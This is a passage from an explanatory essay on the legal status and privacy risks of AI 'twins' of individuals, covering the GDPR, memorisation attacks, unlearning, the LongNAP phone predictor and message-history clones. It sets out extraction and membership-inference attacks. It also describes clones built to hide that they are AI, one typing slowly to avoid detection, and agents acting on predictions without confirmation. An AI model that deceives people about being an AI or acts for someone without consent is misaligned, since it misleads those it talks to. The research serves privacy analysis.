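The paragraph doesn't mention clicks, keystrokes or code edits, but its reasoning seems to apply to them too. One objection is that nobody would recognise Ruth from how she approves an invoice, the way people recognise a voice. However, the law only requires that someone can identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use, and her employer can do so because it has filed the adapter under her name.

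The twin's clicks are about Ruth even though they are predictions and may be wrong. A cloned voice also speaks sentences that its owner never said, and the EDPB accepts elsewhere in the opinion that personal data from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically.

A very poor twin is harder to classify. In the Pencil Code study, information about the pupil hardly made the generated programs more like the real ones. If Ines's embedding contained nothing particular to her, one could argue that the output related to her only through its label. But the probes found some of the pupils' habits in the embeddings. The EU's Court of Justice has held since a 2017 case about exam scripts that information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content. A school that used a bad forecast to place Ines in a class would therefore be using information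 about her.

A personal adapter is the closest match to the voice clone, since its developer trains it on one person's records to reproduce that person. A user embedding, such as Ines's 768 numbers, imitates her together with the shared model, but the numbers describe only her, so they very probably count as her personal data. The shared weights alone imitate no particular pupil, and neither does a model of novice programmers in general, so the EDPB's ordinary test for anonymity applies to both. The question hardly arises for twins that work by prompt or retrieval, because the builder doesn't change the weights and the stored records are plainly personal data.

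### The test for other models

According to the EDPB, a developer who claims that a model is anonymous must persuade the authority that there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. As with any claim of anonymity, the authority considers the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

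Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. *TRAP* (2026), a study of memorisation in fine-tuned models, cites an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues. Across all patients, the auditors' attack was barely better than chance at identifying whose scans had been in the training data. But for some patients it was almost always right, and a disproportionate number of them came from under-represented groups. A clerk with unusual habits might be similarly exposed in a model trained on 400 clerks' activity logs.

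The EDPB allows authorities to expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anyone can download. Authorities should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, how it trained the model and which attacks it tested the model against. Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. If the documentation doesn't show that the developer took effective measures, the authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

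Among the training methods, the EDPB gives most weight to privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. A developer can extend this guarantee to cover everything one person contributed. That would suit a model of novices in general but not a twin, because the model could not imitate Ruth if her log had barely affected its weights.

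### How fine-tuned models leak

*The Model's Language Matters* (2025), which compares privacy risks across languages, identifies extraction and membership inference as two central ideas in this research.

In extraction, an attacker gets the model to output a record from its training data. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a shared model on the messages of thousands of clerks, including Ruth's. An attacker types "did we say 30 days", and the model continues with "or 60? he always pushes", which is the rest of a message Ruth wrote.

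In membership inference, the attacker has a piece of text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they have trained on, so an unusually high probability suggests the text was included. With a personal twin, everyone knows whose log the builder used, but they may not know whether it included a search for a migraine clinic.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a typical extraction test. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on emails from the energy company Enron. They used LoRA, an adapter method also used for personal twins, and varied how often each target email appeared in the training set. They then gave the model the part of an email that came before a phone number and had it continue with the most likely text, to see whether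 it produced the number.

Repetition strongly affects what a model memorises. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) extends this work to fine-tuning, with sensitive data at six levels of repetition. Activity logs are extremely repetitive, since people write to the same colleagues and open the same files every day. According to the 2026 paper, a record that is missing from the model's most likely answer may still appear when someone samples many answers. A test that makes one attempt per record will therefore miss some leaks.

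Fine-tuning can increase or reduce leakage. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), it increased the leakage of every type of identifier on a synthetic dataset, compared with the original model, but reduced the total on a small set of pathology records. The original model had already been producing plausible postcodes. Fine-tuning suppressed these but made the model memorise more of the real names, so a falling total can hide a growing risk to actual patients. Leakage also depended heavily on the attack, and on one measure the strongest attack recovered more than ten times as many distinct items as giving the model the true beginning of a record.

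*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing names beforehand reduces leakage but doesn't necessarily end it. It also tests defences on planted personal details that are not conventional identifiers. Ruth's "he always pushes" contains no name, but everybody in the office may know who "he" is. The same paper cites work by Sander and colleagues showing that a model's word-for-word recall doesn't necessarily predict what it will reveal in answer to an ordinary question. A developer who searches the output only for exact copies could therefore pass a model that discloses the same facts in other words.

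These experiments used emails, medical records and similar text, so their results are more relevant to twins built from messages than to models trained only on clicks.

### The argument that weights contain no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority reached a very different conclusion. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that a language model stores no personal data, so merely storing the model is not processing under the GDPR. *Do large language models store personal data?* (poklaszlo, 2024) quotes this thesis.

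The argument is that training breaks text into fragments and adjusts numbers that represent relations between them, so nobody can open the file and find an entry for Ruth. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), the authority concluded that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". People would keep their rights over the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the model, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position* explains, but they would have no claim on the weights. The authority also considered that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

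Hamburg's position is attractive in practice because, if weights can contain personal data, every business that uses someone else's model has to ask how the developer trained it. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* says this would take considerable effort.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply that language models memorise at least some of their training data, word for word or nearly so. If those data identify someone, the GDPR still applies after training ends. The EDPB likewise says that information can relate to a person even when a machine has encoded it in a way that hides the connection.

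In *Language models with and without personal data*, the law firm VISCHER takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that brings out personal data. This test works well for a general chatbot, where few users will type the words that bring out one clerk's phone number. A twin easily meets the test, because people use Ruth's twin to find out what Ruth would do.

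Hamburg's reasoning is of little help to the builder of a twin, because a personal adapter has the targeted association with an individual that the authority found missing in general language models. The dispute matters more for the shared weights used with a set of embeddings, and for models that learn office work or programming from many people at once.

### Coded data and the Digital Omnibus

An embedding filed under a code also raises the question of who has to be able to identify the person. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) addressed this in September 2025 in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025), the case followed the 2017 resolution of Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board had invited comments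 from former shareholders and creditors, and it sent some of the comments, labelled with codes, to the accounting firm Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them.

Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the ruling. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the organisation must inform people when it collects their data, even if the recipient will see only codes.

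Suppose Ines's school, in a country where the GDPR applies, gives a software company her embedding under a random number and keeps the key that links the number to her. If the company has no reasonable means of finding out who she is, the embedding may not be personal data for the company. It remains personal data for the school, which must tell her family about the company. This changes for the company once it runs a tutor for her, because it must then connect the embedding to the child using the tutor. A twin trained on messages will often write things that identify its owner, even if its file is labelled only with a code.

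The ruling on opinions concerned views that people had actually expressed. The court did not have to decide about views that a model attributes to them, so the ruling does not settle the status of a twin's simulated opinions.

The new definition of personal data that the member states rejected would have written this recipient-by-recipient approach into law. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, writing that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

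A draft by the Council of the EU from earlier in 2026 proposed a new Article 29a instead. It would move part of the identifiability test from the recitals into the law itself and have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents outsiders from identifying people. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the compromise for abandoning a useful reform while giving the EDPB more power.

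The European Parliament is due to agree its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Its members have tabled many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 of them on data protection and online privacy.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

Ruth's employer cannot safely rely on her consent, because she may not feel free to refuse, so it might rely on legitimate interest instead. The EDPB sets out three steps, the first of which is that the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Finding out where invoices get stuck would qualify, but keeping a model of Ruth in case it becomes useful would not.

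Next, the processing must be necessary, which means that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive method would achieve it. The wholesaler would probably struggle to show this, since a count of delays or a model of clerks in general could show where invoices get stuck. A twin of Ruth looks necessary only if the employer wants to know something about Ruth in particular, and that aim makes the last step harder to pass.

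In that step, the employer weighs its interest against Ruth's. The EDPB's factors include the nature and volume of the data, the relationship between the two sides, possible consequences such as discrimination at work, and what she could reasonably expect. A line in a privacy policy doesn't by itself create an expectation. The EDPB also distinguishes data used to adjust a service for one user from data used to change it for everyone. Ruth may well expect her software to remember her screen settings, but she is much less likely to expect a model that can answer Piet in her place.

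If Ruth's interests seem to outweigh the employer's, the employer can add safeguards beyond what the law requires. The EDPB suggests a pause between collecting data and training on them, which gives people time to exercise their rights, and an opt-out that needs no justification. Developers can also replace real names with invented ones. This would help Piet more than Ruth, because her twin has to reproduce her habits, whatever names appear in the logs. Even with these safeguards, Ruth can object under Article 21, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests.

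The Digital Omnibus could make this easier for employers. Article 88bis of the member states' text covers processing in the context of AI. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads it as a presumption that companies have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they train or use AI. Rudl describes it more cautiously, as permission to train on personal data where a legitimate interest exists, with Article 6 still the legal basis and the right to object intact. If noyb is right, the burden would shift to Ruth to show why her employer may not train on her log.

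### When the training was unlawful

If the wholesaler trains the twin without a legal basis, the EDPB says that an authority can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the authority may consider the gravity of the breach, the risk to the people concerned, the cost and whether retraining would fix the problem. An order to erase Ruth's adapter should be fairly easy to justify, since deletion costs little and nobody else's model depends on it, but an order to erase a shared model that serves 400 clerks would be harder to justify.

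If the same company later uses the model, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects that use. The breach counts against the company when it relies on legitimate interest. A different company that acquires the model must make its own enquiries. It should check, for instance, whether the data came from a data breach and whether a court or regulator has already found the training unlawful. This matters especially for adapters, because they are small and easy to share.

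The EDPB also considers a developer who trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the developer can prove that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect that operation. The builder of a twin cannot do this, because a twin must relate to a specific person. National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

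### What a deletion request requires

Under Article 17, people can demand erasure if they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains, if they object successfully, or if the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include research that erasure would seriously impair, so withdrawal terms in research need separate attention. Under Article 19, the controller must tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

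If the model's weights are personal data, storing them is processing, so the operator needs a legal basis to keep them after Ruth withdraws her consent. If the weights are anonymous, the operator can delete her log and keep using the model.

| Construction | What the operator must erase | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the prompt | The log, any summary and stored requests | Copies at an outside model company |
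| Retrieval | The records and the numbers computed from them | Copies in other people's stores |
| User embedding | The log and her list of numbers | Traces in the shared weights |
| Personal adapter | The log and every copy of the adapter | Copies that recipients fail to delete |
| One model fine-tuned on many people's logs | The log and, if the weights fail the anonymity test, her traces in them | Traces that only retraining would surely remove |

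Piet can make requests too. If Ruth's adapter can reproduce his messages, the wholesaler would have to retrain it without them, even if Ruth is happy with it as it is.

Machine unlearning methods aim to avoid retraining the whole of a large shared model. In the exact version, the developer splits the training data into portions from the start and trains a separate part of the model on each. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the part that used their data. This guarantees that the deleted data no longer influences the model, but the developer has to plan for it before training, and the model may lose some accuracy.

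Approximate unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights until its outputs no longer seem to reveal the record. It is difficult to tell whether the information is gone or only harder to reach. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods that also try to preserve the model's general ability. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the information the methods were meant to remove. That figure rose to 83 per cent after the team compressed the weights to four bits each, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware.

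Researchers are still studying how to remove memorised details without losing the benefits of fine-tuning, which is one of the two main questions in *TRAP*. The EDPB is suitably careful when it lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among possible safeguards. An operator who relies on approximate unlearning would still have to show that the model passes the anonymity test, using attacks that test for more than exact recall.

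### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models without first deciding whether the weights are personal data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required the app's owner to delete algorithms it had built with data collected without parental consent.

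The case against Edmodo, a platform for schools, is the closest of these to Ines's. In 2023 the Commission alleged that Edmodo had collected children's data without valid consent from parents or schools and used it for advertising. The settlement required Edmodo to delete models and algorithms developed with such data. A company that trained pupil embeddings on unlawfully collected logs could similarly be ordered to delete both the embeddings and the shared weights. But the Commission would have to bring a case, and a parent cannot demand this remedy under COPPA.

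## Phone-use predictors at Stanford and training on the person's own machine

A deletion order only helps after a company has collected a log and trained on it. Local training, on a device or server that the modelled person controls, could keep the log from reaching a company. The case for it is especially strong for phones, whose logs mix messages, banking, shopping and idle scrolling. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained behavioural twins on such logs at Stanford and suggested moving models of this kind onto people's own machines, though they did not do so in their own experiment.

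### From screenshots to a predictor

The team took its data from an earlier project that had continuously captured screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. It picked 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in March and April 2021. Their 1.9 million screenshots covered about 1,800 hours of screen time. Stanford's ethics board approved the collection and labelling. European law would probably treat this reuse as compatible research, but a phone company would find that harder to claim if it reused its customers' screenshots in the same way.

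A program called NAPsack turned the screenshots into an activity log. It dropped near-identical ones, split the rest into batches and passed each batch to a language model that accepts images, which wrote a short description of each action. The resulting log contained about 360,000 actions and required no effort from the 20 people.

The team checked the labelling on three ten-minute recordings of an author's computer use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the program's descriptions matched human ones at 0.70 when it had pictures, keystrokes and clicks, and at 0.60 when it had only pictures. The phone data had only pictures, so some of the labels treated as correct answers for the predictor are probably wrong.

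The predictor, LongNAP, combines fine-tuning with retrieval. Each person gets a searchable memory of notes and a LoRA adapter on an open Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Suppose Ruth, the accounts clerk, has LongNAP on her own phone. One evening she reads a message from her sister about their mother's birthday and opens her calendar.

The model receives descriptions of her last 16 actions, with screenshots for the last two. It first writes a few words about the situation, perhaps "mother birthday present sister". Those words become a search query over the memory, which holds notes the model wrote on earlier occasions, together with the actions that prompted them. The search scores each note by the words it shares with the query, then multiplies that score by

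e^(−0.5 × age in days)

A note from yesterday keeps 61 per cent of its score, and one from a week ago keeps 3 per cent. The search returns up to five notes, such as "compares prices late at night, then asks Piet". The model uses them to write a fuller note and predict Ruth's next eight actions, which might include opening a shopping app, comparing two scarves and sending Piet a link.

For each moment in the log, the model makes four attempts to predict what Ruth did next. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash compares each predicted sequence with the real one and scores it from 0 to 1. The training procedure then adjusts the adapter to make the better attempts more likely, and saves the note from the best attempt to the memory.

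A person can read and understand these notes, unlike the adapter's weights. One published example is "Procrastinates heavily on paper writing and figures", and another describes a user who systematically browses houses on a map. Shaikh and colleagues have not tested whether the notes are accurate. A wrong guess about Ruth could stay in the memory and influence later predictions.

### What a score of 0.38 means

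The team trained one model per person on the first two weeks of data, used the third week to choose the best version and tested it on the fourth.

| Method | Mean score over 20 people |
|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted with recent actions | 0.18 |
| Qwen, with similar past actions added by retrieval | 0.20 |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted with recent actions | 0.26 |
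| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with similar past actions added | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

The score measures how closely a whole predicted sequence resembles the real one, so 0.38 does not mean that 38 per cent of the predictions came true. The team treats 0.5 as the point where the two sequences share the same actions, though details or order may differ. In an example that scored 0.42, the model correctly predicted that a computer user would return to a cricket match and watch it full screen, but did not predict that the user would keep switching to a work dashboard.

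By that standard, 17.1 per cent of LongNAP's predictions were well aligned with what followed. To measure confidence, the team sampled 20 predictions for the same moment and checked how much the samples agreed. Where agreement was highest, the figure rose to 25.9 per cent. That is a respectable result for predicting eight open-ended actions in a row, but about three in four of the most confident predictions were still not well aligned.

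Gemini supplied the scores in both training and testing, so LongNAP may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. Two authors therefore compared pairs of predictions from different methods against the real sequence. They preferred LongNAP's in 79 per cent of the comparisons that included it. This supports the ranking in the table, but the better prediction in a pair can still be poor.

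Individual scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two people with the highest scores used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, and Gemini with retrieval already scored 0.42 for that person. A high score can therefore come from a repetitive routine as much as from a good model.

The team also trained one shared model on ten people and tested it on five others, giving each of the five a separate memory. The shared model averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.38 for models trained on those five people individually. Unlike in the Pencil Code study, training on the individual made a substantial difference.

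### Predicting a person and acting for them

Shaikh and colleagues released two extensions as demonstrations, without reporting how well they work. The first, powerNAP, trains continuously. It labels Ruth's actions as they happen, trains on each one once and then discards it, but it never resets its memory. If the memory's entries have the same form as LongNAP's, they include the actions behind each note, so part of the log remains in memory.

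The second, SleepWalk, passes LongNAP's predictions to a commercial agent that operates a computer and carries out the predicted actions. With the accuracy above, an assistant that acted on every confident prediction would often do something Ruth was not about to do. She could close a wrongly opened app in a second, but a message or payment sent by mistake could do much more harm.

Even a correct prediction is a poor reason to act. If Ruth tends to message a former boyfriend at midnight, LongNAP is rewarded for predicting the message, even though she may be grateful if someone delays it. The Stanford team raises the similar case of a habitual procrastinator whose assistant helps them procrastinate. According to *Proactive Computing*, a 2026 paper on systems that act without a request, a system must determine what is likely to happen and also whether an intervention is useful, acceptable,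 trustworthy and safe.

Acting on predictions also contaminates the training data. LongNAP learns from what the person did after each prediction. When SleepWalk performs the predicted action, the log contains an action that Ruth never chose, and continuous training could reinforce it as if it were her habit. The developer would have to mark the assistant's actions and exclude them from training.

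A forecast can do harm even if nobody uses it to automate anything. A manager who reads that Ruth will probably look at job advertisements after lunch may treat her as disloyal before she has looked at any, even though the forecast is more likely to be wrong than right.

Other designs ask the user before acting. The phone agent in *Act2Intention* (2026) displays a predicted task and starts it only if the user accepts. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns from how its user responds to offers of help. Ten people used it for a week. The team measured its timing with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the assistant makes unwanted offers or misses moments when someone wants help. The score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. One author's copy learned to offer help while the author filled in a "TODO" and to stay silent while the author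 reviewed the whole document.

An assistant that learns from the suggestions its user refuses has some evidence of what the user wants, which a log of past behaviour often lacks. But people may still accept suggestions without reading them, so permission to predict what a user will do should not include permission to do it for them. Messages, payments and deletions should each need separate confirmation.

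### Where the labelling, training and judging ran

None of LongNAP's main steps ran on the phones of the people it modelled. Gemini labelled the screenshots through a private Google Cloud connection, the only kind of service the researchers' institution had approved for health data. The researchers trained LongNAP on eight data-centre graphics processors that they managed. Gemini also did the judging, so it received descriptions of what people had done during training too.

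The labelling program is free to download and also uses Gemini by default, according to GeneralUserModels' *NAPsack*, the project's public code page. Someone who follows the quick-start instructions will therefore send pictures of their screen to Google. Users can instead choose a model on their own machine or an outside service that processes the data in sealed hardware. Each labelled session leaves a folder of screenshots, raw input events and captions on the user's disk.

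Shaikh and colleagues expect cheaper models to make training and prediction on people's own devices practical. Where that is still too difficult, they suggest having a small local model remove private details before anything leaves the device, limiting what goes to a larger model, or routing requests so the provider cannot link them. They also suggest not fine-tuning on any specific user, which lowered the score from 0.38 to about 0.26 in their tests. They warn that people are likely to disclose more than they otherwise would, because recording is so easy and a proactive assistant is useful.

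### What local training prevents and what it leaves

If Ruth records, labels and trains on her own phone, no vendor receives her log, so no vendor can reuse it for another product, lose it in a breach or hand it over to a court. This protection holds only if everything computed from the log also stays on the phone. Some schemes keep the raw records on the phone but send training updates to a server. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that others can use such updates to reconstruct the records.

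Local training does not stop anyone from copying the result. In *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a personal adapter for a small model takes up about 35 megabytes, roughly as much as a few photographs. Someone with brief access to Ruth's unlocked phone could copy the adapter and probe the twin elsewhere for text from her log. An automatic backup might also upload it to the company she meant to avoid.

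A thief or a police officer who takes the phone gets the log, the notes and the twin. The notes summarise in plain words what an investigator would otherwise have to piece together from thousands of screenshots. An investigator might also query the twin and mistake its predictions for evidence.

Who controls the device matters more than where it is. If the wholesaler that employs Ruth administers her work laptop, it can access a twin trained there even if no data leave the building. A partner who set up her phone and knows the passcode has similar access. Local training may even make things worse for someone in Ruth's position, because there is no vendor who might notice the misuse or close the account at her request. Shao and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could become a surveillance tool, and say any deployment must have explicit, informed and revocable consent.

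Local training also doesn't protect the other people on Ruth's screen, such as Piet, whose messages go into her twin wherever it is trained.

### Personal models on phones and home computers

People can already fine-tune a personal model on ordinary hardware, though none of the systems below is as broad as LongNAP. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that learns to write emails in its owner's style. The program has a model write a short instruction for each email the owner has sent, then fine-tunes the model to produce the email from the instruction.

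Training with less memory did little harm to the quality of the emails. Six people rated generated emails on a scale from 1 to 3. Models trained on the rater's own mail averaged 2.65 with a memory-saving adapter and 2.56 with full fine-tuning, while a model that used retrieval without this training averaged 2.10.

An impersonator can make the same savings. The team trained models on only 75 emails and asked acquaintances of the senders which messages looked machine-written. The acquaintances suspected 32 per cent of the models' emails and 24 per cent of the genuine ones, though the test used only 25 of each. A former colleague with an old inbox could make such a model without any outside service. A rule has to require that the modelled person controls the machine, or the colleague's model would count as local training.

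Second Me, an open-source framework for building an "AI self", promises that a person's information will stay "local and completely private". It also offers a space where people's AI selves can work together. Its documentation mentions API calls during retraining, which send requests to whatever model the user has configured. If that model runs on someone else's server, part of the process is not local, so a user would have to check this setting before relying on the promise.

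Geyko and colleagues trained personal adapters for a model with 3 billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro. They used films that 100 people had tagged, and tested how well the model predicted each person's later tags. Adapters trained on the phone were almost as accurate as those trained on a server, at 48.6 per cent against 48.8 per cent. Without personal adapters, the model on the phone was right 36.6 per cent of the time.

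But most people gained little from having an adapter. Those with fewer than 100 records gained 0 to 4 points on average, while the eight people with longer histories gained 17. On two other tasks with enough test data, personal adapters tested on a server added less than one point over all questions. The main loss of quality comes from having to use a small model. The phone could not train a model of 8 billion weights on examples of realistic length, because the operating system stopped the process when it ran out of memory.

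The personal adapters also depended on earlier server training, which used many other people's records to teach the model the task. Ruth's history can stay private on her phone, but the model still relies on data about strangers.

| System | Reported hardware and cost |
|---|---|
| Panza, from Nicolicioiu and colleagues | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory, or under 15 GB with compressed weights; usually under an hour |
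| Second Me | 8 GB of memory for a model of about 0.8 billion weights, 32 GB for about 2.8 billion, on Windows or Linux |
| Phone training, from Geyko and colleagues | iPhone 17 Pro; nearly two hours and about half a battery charge for 405 product reviews |
| Coco, from Shao and colleagues | One RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, or a DGX Spark desktop computer |

Training on the phone also has practical drawbacks. The iPhone heated up and slowed to about half its initial speed, and training had to run with the app open and the screen on. Training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before it finished. With the phone plugged in, the same job took a little over seven hours.

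During a week-long study, Coco adapted by rewriting its own instructions, without changing its weights. Screenshots and memory stayed on each participant's device. One part of Coco observes the screen. A separate part carries out tasks, and it receives a summary of recent activity and can search the memory. If a user runs this second part in the cloud, the summaries leave the device but the screenshots do not.

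A newer technique produces a personal adapter without training on the device. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), the developer trains a second network in advance, and that network then converts a person's text into an adapter on the phone. A law that regulated only "training" might not cover this technique, although it produces the same kind of file.

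### What a local-training rule would have to specify

A rule should count training as local only if no one but the modelled person can administer the machine, read its files or change its settings. A rule that required training "on the device" would allow training on the wholesaler's laptop and forbid it on Ruth's own server at home.

The rule for logs should cover recording, labelling and judging as well as training. Otherwise, a company could send every screenshot to an outside model for labelling and still call the system local because the weights never left the phone. The person should be able to pause recording and exclude particular apps, and banking, health and private messages should be excluded by default. The program should delete screenshots as soon as it has labelled them, and the labels should have a fixed expiry date.

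The rule should protect the weights, and the notes, summaries and instructions that personalise the model, as strictly as the log. This should apply whether the weights came from training or from a network that generates adapters. All of it should be encrypted and left out of cloud backups unless the person holds the only key. Encryption will not protect Ruth from someone who knows her passcode, so the twin also needs a separate lock and a visible record of when anyone used or copied it.

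Exporting a personal model is harder than copying a file because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. Chen and colleagues report that Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. Their system, Heirloom, has the old personal model answer a set of questions and trains a new adapter to give the same answers. On film tagging with stored film descriptions, the new adapter scored within 1.7 percentage points of one retrained on the person's original tags. One such transfer on a OnePlus 15 phone took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

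An export rule could therefore require vendors to support this kind of transfer and to supply the notes and instructions in readable form. But making a twin easy to export would also make it easier for others to demand. The rule should bar employers, schools and insurers from asking for one even if the person consents, because that consent would seldom be freely given.

Heirloom works even after the phone has erased the person's tags, because the old model largely reproduces them. If Ruth deletes her log before an upgrade, her habits can still pass from the old adapter to the new one. A full deletion therefore has to include the log, the notes, every adapter and backup, and any later adapter trained on an earlier one's answers. Erasing only LongNAP's memory would probably leave a working predictor, since a version trained without retrieval still averaged 0.32 on five people.

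Removing a single item is harder, because it means retraining the adapter, and a system like powerNAP has already deleted the log it would need. One solution is to keep a short, encrypted log and regularly rebuild the adapter from scratch, so that anything she removes from the log disappears from the adapter at the next rebuild. On a phone, each rebuild could take a night of charging.

Using written instructions avoids the rebuild. A person can read them and delete a line, but the system must also delete the records behind that line so that it doesn't learn the same thing again. On Shao and colleagues' benchmark, adapting the instructions worked better than training an adapter for two of the three models they tested.

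## A clone built from ten years of messages, and the people who never agreed

Most people's longest activity log is their message history, and other people wrote much of it. In a November 2026 paper, Wellyanto and colleagues built a behavioural twin of their lead author from his message history and had his friends try to tell the two apart. He had collected 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024 on six services, including iMessage, WhatsApp and the dating app Tinder. He wrote 38.9 per cent of them, and his 2,949 correspondents wrote the other 265,000 or so.

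The twin uses prompts and retrieval, with no fine-tuning. For each reply, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, received about 31,000 tokens, or word pieces. About 25,000 of these came from the 50 excerpts of old messages that best matched the current chat. The rest included instructions, notes on the author's writing habits, the results of a personality questionnaire and a 2,400-word autobiography that took him an hour to write. Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents. The system paused before answering and typed at 40 words a minute so that its speed would not reveal that it was an AI.

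### Ten minutes with a friend or an impostor

The Personal Imitation Game has three players who know one another. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with the other two. One is the target, who behaves naturally, and the other pretends to be the target. Together they plan something, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, such as what one player gave another for a birthday. The interrogator then guesses which player is the target.

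When only humans played, interrogators guessed correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, about the rate expected by chance. Under these rules, people could not reliably recognise their own friends, so a machine that fools them has passed an easy test.

Twenty of the lead author's friends then played in pairs, without knowing that a machine was involved. In the first round, the twin took the author's place and one friend tried to impersonate the author. The other friend chose the twin as the real author in 7 of 10 games. In the third round, each friend chatted with both the author and the twin, and chose the author as the real one in 13 of 20 games.

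A fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as 7 in 10 about 34 per cent of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 13 in 20 about 26 per cent of the time. The first result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent, so it doesn't establish that the twin imitates the author better than his friends do. The second result doesn't establish that his friends couldn't tell the difference. If they could pick him out 65 per cent of the time in the long run, a test of 20 games would reach the usual threshold for significance only about one time in four.

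The design also makes the two results hard to compare. Every friend had read the twin's messages in the first round before meeting it again in the third, when the author was answering two chats at once. He had recruited the players, all men, from his own circle. The team didn't test a version with instructions but no archive, and concedes that the instructions alone might explain much of what they saw. Still, the players had known the author for 2 to 13 years, and 14 of the 20 reported no suspicion when researchers asked afterwards whether anyone in the games might have been an AI.

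Friends mostly recognised the twin because it overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating "Yo bruh" three times. When one player called it incompetent, it didn't push back as the author would have. In another game the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party, and the twin ignored the remark.

### What fine-tuning adds, and why strangers are easier to fool

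Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) did use fine-tuning in *IMPersona*. They built twins of 12 people and recruited 114 acquaintances as judges. Each judge chatted with one partner for three minutes, then decided whether it was the person they knew or an AI.

| Chat partner | Judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
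| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all available messages | 42% |
| The same, with memory | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The Llama model has only 8 billion weights, and training and running a twin cost less than five dollars in computing. "Memory" here means retrieving summaries of past conversations. Adding it to the fully trained model raised the pass rate by less than the margin of error, although judges found the twin more human on topics that called for personal knowledge. The prompted models wrote too politely and too eagerly. But the team didn't test a prompted Llama, so the table doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of changing models. Newer models might also follow a style prompt better.

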